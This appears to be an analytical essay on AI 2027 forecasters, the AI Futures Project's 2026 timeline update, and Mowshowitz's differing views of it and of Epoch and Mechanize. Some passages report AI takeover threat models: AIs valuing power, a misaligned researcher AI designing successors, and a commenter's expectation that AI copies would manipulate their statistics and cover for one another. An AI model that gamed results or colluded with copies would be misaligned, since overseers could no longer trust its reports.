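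Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, and thought AC would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The weak point is the starting value. One METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in a survey. With the other inputs unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives spring 2029 and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027.

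The team added a third method based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

### The November 2026 update

Three months later, the team made its largest change after METR conducted a study inside Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They convert this to a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

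This is a larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because more productive employees would still have to share the same compute. The team then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
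- Keeping only the runs of the team's own model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also match a slower pace in May.

All the authors concluded that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This condition makes the newer dates a little hard to compare with the older ones, because until August the team hadn't settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing development.

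The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Most of the team's methods use data from Anthropic, so they aren't independent of one another. A SAR also needs judgement as well as speed. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

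Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. His estimate seems reasonable to adopt, given how much a single report differed from the team's previous forecast.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster began with "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly expected models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping US controls on chip exports. But he expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, and Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to have more influence than it has had so far. Alexander praises the essay highly in his announcement of AI 2027, though he co-wrote AI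 2027 with Kokotajlo and so isn't a neutral judge.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found that nearly all of AI 2027's predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. In February 2026 the team graded its own predictions for 2025 and concluded that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this figure depended on measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the team's estimate of uplift was only 17% of what it had predicted. A member of the team replied that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI is speeding up research, which the rest of the scenario depends on.

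By August the team estimated that progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. It acknowledged a few clear misses. AI hadn't become as prominent in opinion polls as predicted, and China hadn't merged its AI companies' projects into a national effort. Then METR's November report put the AI-driven speed-up of research about five months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, AI is now speeding up research more than the scenario predicted, whereas in February the team found that the speed-up was far less than predicted.

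Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated it. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, as AI 2027 was until recently.

### What Kokotajlo and Lifland fear and recommend

Kokotajlo told the New York Times in 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. In AI 2027, the AIs come to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power. Lifland recalled in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team gave this perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He added that any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right, so this figure is not his estimate of the total risk.

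Both men signed the November update, which warns that companies are not on track to align a SAR. They fear that a misaligned SAR would design its own successors, and that China could steal the training method, or perhaps the model itself. The update calls for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

The team had described such an agreement in July 2026 in a second long scenario, AI 2040: Plan A. Unlike AI 2027, the AI Futures Project presents this scenario as a recommendation, and considers it plausible enough to aim for. In it, the US and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In August, Lifland and four colleagues followed it with tentative proposals for regulation within the US.

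Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September, when he still gave a SAR only even odds of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, the day of the new forecast, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies make verified disclosures of how they divide up their compute. On 18 November it published a plan to slow frontier development by reallocating that compute. The plan fits the team's model, in which compute for experiments is the main limit on research once AI has taken over coding.

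## Why did Mowshowitz back one and question the other?

Mowshowitz supports the AI Futures Project because of how Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the group's tabletop exercise, and who read AI 2027. He has said much less about Epoch, and his doubts about it come mostly from April 2025, when three of its researchers left to found a company that aims to automate all work.

### Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI

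When Kokotajlo resigned in 2024, OpenAI wanted him to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. Departing staff who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI. He guessed in a LessWrong comment that the equity would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth.

Kokotajlo didn't lose his equity in the end. After Vox reported on the non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, OpenAI promised not to take back vested equity and released most former staff from the terms. Luisa Rodriguez, interviewing Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, introduced him as having given up millions of dollars. The 80,000 Hours website more accurately says he risked losing the money.

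Mowshowitz credits Kokotajlo with making it possible for others at OpenAI to speak up. This seems largely right. The agreement barred signers from even mentioning that it existed, so it helped to have someone who hadn't signed. Journalists who obtained the documents also deserve some credit.

A reader commenting on the 2024 guide asked what anyone had revealed in the six months since OpenAI lifted the terms, apart from the fact that the terms had existed. Little had come out, though Kokotajlo did tell the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this and later confirmed it. Former staff still had a duty to keep OpenAI's secrets, but they had gained the right to criticise the company, which is useful even if they have no scandal to report.

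Mowshowitz also thinks donors should reward Kokotajlo for what he has already done. In the 2024 guide, Mowshowitz wrote "We need to back his play", although he wasn't sure he would have made the same choice. His general case for this kind of funding is that applying for grants distracts people and pushes them towards work that is easy to explain to funders, and that donors who only ask what their next dollar will achieve end up rewarding groups that put their best work at risk.

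Rewarding Kokotajlo for what he did in 2024 could encourage the next employee in his position, if that person expects something similar. A grant to the AI Futures Project is a rather indirect way to do this, because it pays for research and most people who leave an AI company won't start a nonprofit that donors want to fund. Kokotajlo's refusal is also better evidence of his honesty than of his skill at forecasting. As evidence of that skill, Mowshowitz relies on "What 2026 Looks Like", which he considers remarkably accurate for such a difficult kind of prediction.

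### The tabletop exercise

In each turn of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the players decide what their characters do over the next few months, and the organisers work out what happens. The group drew on about 25 of these exercises when it wrote AI 2027.

Mowshowitz first played the exercise at The Curve, an AI conference, and has played several times since. He already thought highly of the group's application, so playing only made him more confident. He also recommends a similar game, Intelligence Rising, and wants more decision makers to play both.

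An exercise like this can show players things that are easy to miss on paper, such as how hard it is for a company to slow down when a rival is three months behind. It is much less useful for estimating how likely an outcome is, because the organisers choose the starting point and decide what each action leads to. One of Mowshowitz's readers ran a version in which the AI model GPT-4o played China and concluded that attacking Taiwan was China's best chance of gaining an advantage. That result would show some players an option they hadn't considered, but not whether China would take it.

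Mowshowitz gives no examples of an official or executive who acted differently after playing, so his support for the exercise is based on his own experience as a player. He is well informed, but he already agreed with much of what the exercise teaches.

### Who read AI 2027

About a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, and video adaptations got millions of views. Shortly after publication, a reader of Mowshowitz's blog asked whether anyone in national security or elite policy circles had noticed it.

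In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest, Kokotajlo. Mowshowitz's statement that Vance read AI 2027 is therefore well supported. His claim that Vance "took it seriously" is harder to judge. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

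That answer suggests that AI 2027 could also have effects its authors don't want. Its "race" ending is a warning about what happens when fear of China stops a company from slowing down, but a politician could conclude from it that America has to win. One reader of Mowshowitz's blog, apparently from outside the US, said AI 2027 had made him more pessimistic because even its good ending seemed to put American interests first and leave out his children.

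Mowshowitz believes the scenario has greatly improved public discussion of AI. It has given people something specific to argue about, but it is much less clear that it has improved any government's decisions.

### Where Mowshowitz agreed and disagreed with the scenario

Mowshowitz had played the AI 2027 exercise, and he reviewed the website before publication and suggested minor changes, so he was not a fully independent judge of it. In his April 2025 post about Kokotajlo and Alexander's appearance on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he wrote that he would back the project again. He thought it had far more research behind it than such forecasts usually do. He also liked that it was specific, because readers could find the exact step where they disagreed.

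On the podcast, Patel doubted there would be an intelligence explosion. He said that AI companies' core research teams have only 20 or 30 people, and that adding far more minds without more compute might not help much. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario already assumes steeply diminishing returns to more researchers. He thought most of the gain comes from AIs that think faster and choose better experiments. Mowshowitz found this convincing and called broad scepticism about it "a rather bizarre position".

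Patel also thought that thousands of AI copies would need a long time to learn to work together, as humans did. Mowshowitz considered the scenario too cautious on this point. He argued that human organisations are slow largely because their members have different goals and don't trust each other, and that copies of one AI that share a goal wouldn't have that problem. At worst, they could organise themselves the way humans do.

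This argument depends on the copies sharing a goal, and in AI 2027 the developers can't be sure what their AIs want. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *AI 2027: Responses* (2025), who had given feedback on an earlier draft of the scenario, expected much more trouble, with some copies manipulating their statistics to get impressive results, others noticing and covering for them, and human staff spending much of their time looking for groups of copies that had gone off course. He also expected that in mid-2027, when the scenario has most of the company's staff unable to contribute, humans would still be better at tasks that take a week or longer. His objection seems stronger than Patel's because it allows for AIs that coordinate well but on the wrong thing.

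Mowshowitz had doubts of his own, mostly about whether the happier ending was too easy. He pointed out that the company needs some luck for a single rollback to be enough, as AI 2027 acknowledges. He also suspected that making the AI reason in readable text would use compute much less efficiently than letting it reason in some internal form, and called this perhaps the key question in the scenario. If he is right, a company that insists on readable reasoning will fall behind one that doesn't.

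He was also unimpressed by the argument that language models have made alignment easier because they understand what people mean. He agreed that their understanding was a pleasant surprise, but thought vague instructions work well now partly because current AIs don't pursue their goals very hard. He expected the original problem to return as AIs became more capable.

Many of the readers who responded were more worried about electricity. One argued that AI companies would need permits, turbines and transformers that take years to get, however much money they had. Another replied that such a profitable industry could outbid other users of electricity. Outbidding a steel mill does free up power, but as the first reader answered, it doesn't build a substation at the data centre. This is a serious problem for the part of the scenario in which factories make millions of robots a month, but a smaller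 one for the earlier part, in which AIs speed up research mainly by using their company's compute better.

Another reader wanted a version in which, during a recession, investors force the company to spend its compute on paying customers instead of research. Mowshowitz's posts focus on whether AI could do what the scenario describes, so they don't really address this possibility.

Mowshowitz predicted that people would argue about how accurate AI 2027 had been unless it turned out to be completely wrong. A reader thought that if it was even roughly right, there would be little disagreement by 2028. Mowshowitz's prediction has held up so far, since there was a dispute in early 2026 over whether events were moving at 65% of the scenario's speed. According to the AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions, the researcher Jan Kulveit bet that by April 2028 AI 2027 would look less accurate than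 "What 2026 Looks Like". Kulveit pays $800 if he loses and gets $100 if he wins, so the team needs an 11% chance of winning to break even. Mowshowitz is one of the possible judges.

In June 2025, titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. Mowshowitz (2025) praised it in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* as detailed, high-quality work, but objected to some of its tone, including the use of the word "bad". He saw the critique as a welcome chance for the team to improve its model, not a reason to think less of the group.

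### The founding of Mechanize

Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett left Epoch to start Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces where AIs can practise whole jobs, including long tasks with no clear measure of success. The company said it wanted to enable "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible, and estimated that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Patel, one of its investors, then interviewed Besiroglu and Erdil on his podcast.

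Mowshowitz (2025) collected the reactions in *You Better Mechanize*. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, respected the founders' work at Epoch but expected the new company to contribute to a runaway increase in AI capabilities. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found it especially jarring that people who had built tests of AI as a public good were now using that work to speed AI up. Another critic joked that Open Philanthropy was feeding its money to AI startups.

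The joke referred to real grants. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, between June 2022 and March 2025. Nothing suggests Epoch passed any of this on to Mechanize, a separate company with its own investors. But the grants paid for years of work that gave the founders knowledge and a reputation useful to a startup.

Besiroglu denied that he and his co-founders had ever been part of the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked to all three over several years, agreed that they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster AI. If so, the founders didn't abandon a cause, although donors could still feel they had paid for something they didn't get.

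The donors did get Epoch's research, which it still publishes for anyone to use. A commenter on *casebash's Shortform* asked one of the people who had left why they hadn't stayed at Epoch, since the commenter thought its work was a much more robust way to do good. That seems like a good defence of Epoch, even though the commenter meant it as a criticism of leaving. The drawback of openness is that AI companies can use the research too. As Ngo pointed out, companies can also use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what to work on next. FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid for, is an obvious example of a test that a company wanted for its own purposes.

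### Mowshowitz's dispute with the founders

Mowshowitz disagreed with the founders mainly about timing. They didn't expect superintelligence before about 2045. If they were right, he thought, automating ordinary jobs sooner could make sense, because people would enjoy the benefits for many years before the most dangerous systems arrived. If superintelligence was near, the same work would leave less time to prepare. Training data that teaches an AI to handle long, vague tasks is useful both for automating jobs and for building superintelligence.

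The founders argued that AI had improved so much because training compute had grown about ten-billion-fold in ten years, and that companies could increase it perhaps another thousandfold before growth slowed. Mowshowitz answered that algorithms were also improving quickly and that AI was already speeding up the work. The founders expected AIs to learn to act independently within three to five years, while he thought they mostly could already. The growth in METR's time horizons since then supports his view, but it is still unclear whether AI can take over whole jobs as quickly.

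Mowshowitz was closer to Besiroglu and Erdil on the intelligence explosion than the tone of his post suggests. Besiroglu accepted that if AGI arrived in 2027, rapid self-improvement would be quite likely, because such an early arrival would mean that AGI doesn't need very much compute. That scenario is now less hypothetical, since the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz also praised Erdil for separating how fast the economy can grow from how large it can eventually get, which economists often confuse when they dismiss forecasts of 30% growth.

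Mowshowitz's harshest criticism was about alignment. Erdil saw no evidence that AIs would become misaligned just because they became superintelligent, and he and Besiroglu seemed comfortable with AIs gradually coming to control most of the world's resources. Mowshowitz asked how anyone with that level of understanding could run an AI safety organisation. He was assuming that Epoch was a safety organisation in the usual sense, but it studied trends and didn't try to align anything, so its founders could be good at their jobs and still be wrong about alignment. However, a donor who cared mainly about preventing an AI takeover would have had good reason to want to know their views on it.

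Mowshowitz concluded that starting Mechanize was an entirely predictable choice given what its founders believed. That November, the founders complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) that critics who accused them of destroying the world had no standard argument for them to answer.

### What Sevilla thinks about risk

Sevilla stayed at Epoch, and his views differ from those of the people who left. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, quoted a January 2025 comment by Sevilla, "I personally take AI risks seriously", as evidence that Epoch's leaders had presented themselves as caring about safety.

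The rest of Sevilla's comment was more mixed. He had become more sceptical about the risk over the previous two years, partly because AI had developed more gradually than he once expected. He worried less about a violent AI takeover than about a few developers gaining too much power and how ordinary people would keep any wealth in the very long run. He also wanted AI to arrive soon enough to benefit his parents, his friends and himself, and would accept some extra risk for that, within limits. He favoured slightly faster development but was nervous about this opinion and thought he could easily be wrong.

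Mowshowitz gave a fair summary of Sevilla's views, writing that he cares about safety, is mainly concerned about concentration of power, and has "substantial motivation to accelerate AI development". He added that a person can reasonably want to move both quickly and safely. He contrasted Sevilla with Besiroglu and Erdil, who seemed happy to hand over the future to AIs, so his criticism of them shouldn't count as criticism of Sevilla.

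Sevilla's wish for faster progress could still affect which questions Epoch studies and how it presents the answers. Distorting the data much would be harder, because Epoch publishes its methods and forecasters with very different views use its results. Mowshowitz has continued to quote Epoch's benchmark scores when he reviews new models. Epoch's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, also kept funding it, giving another $8.5 million in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, and far more in October 2026.
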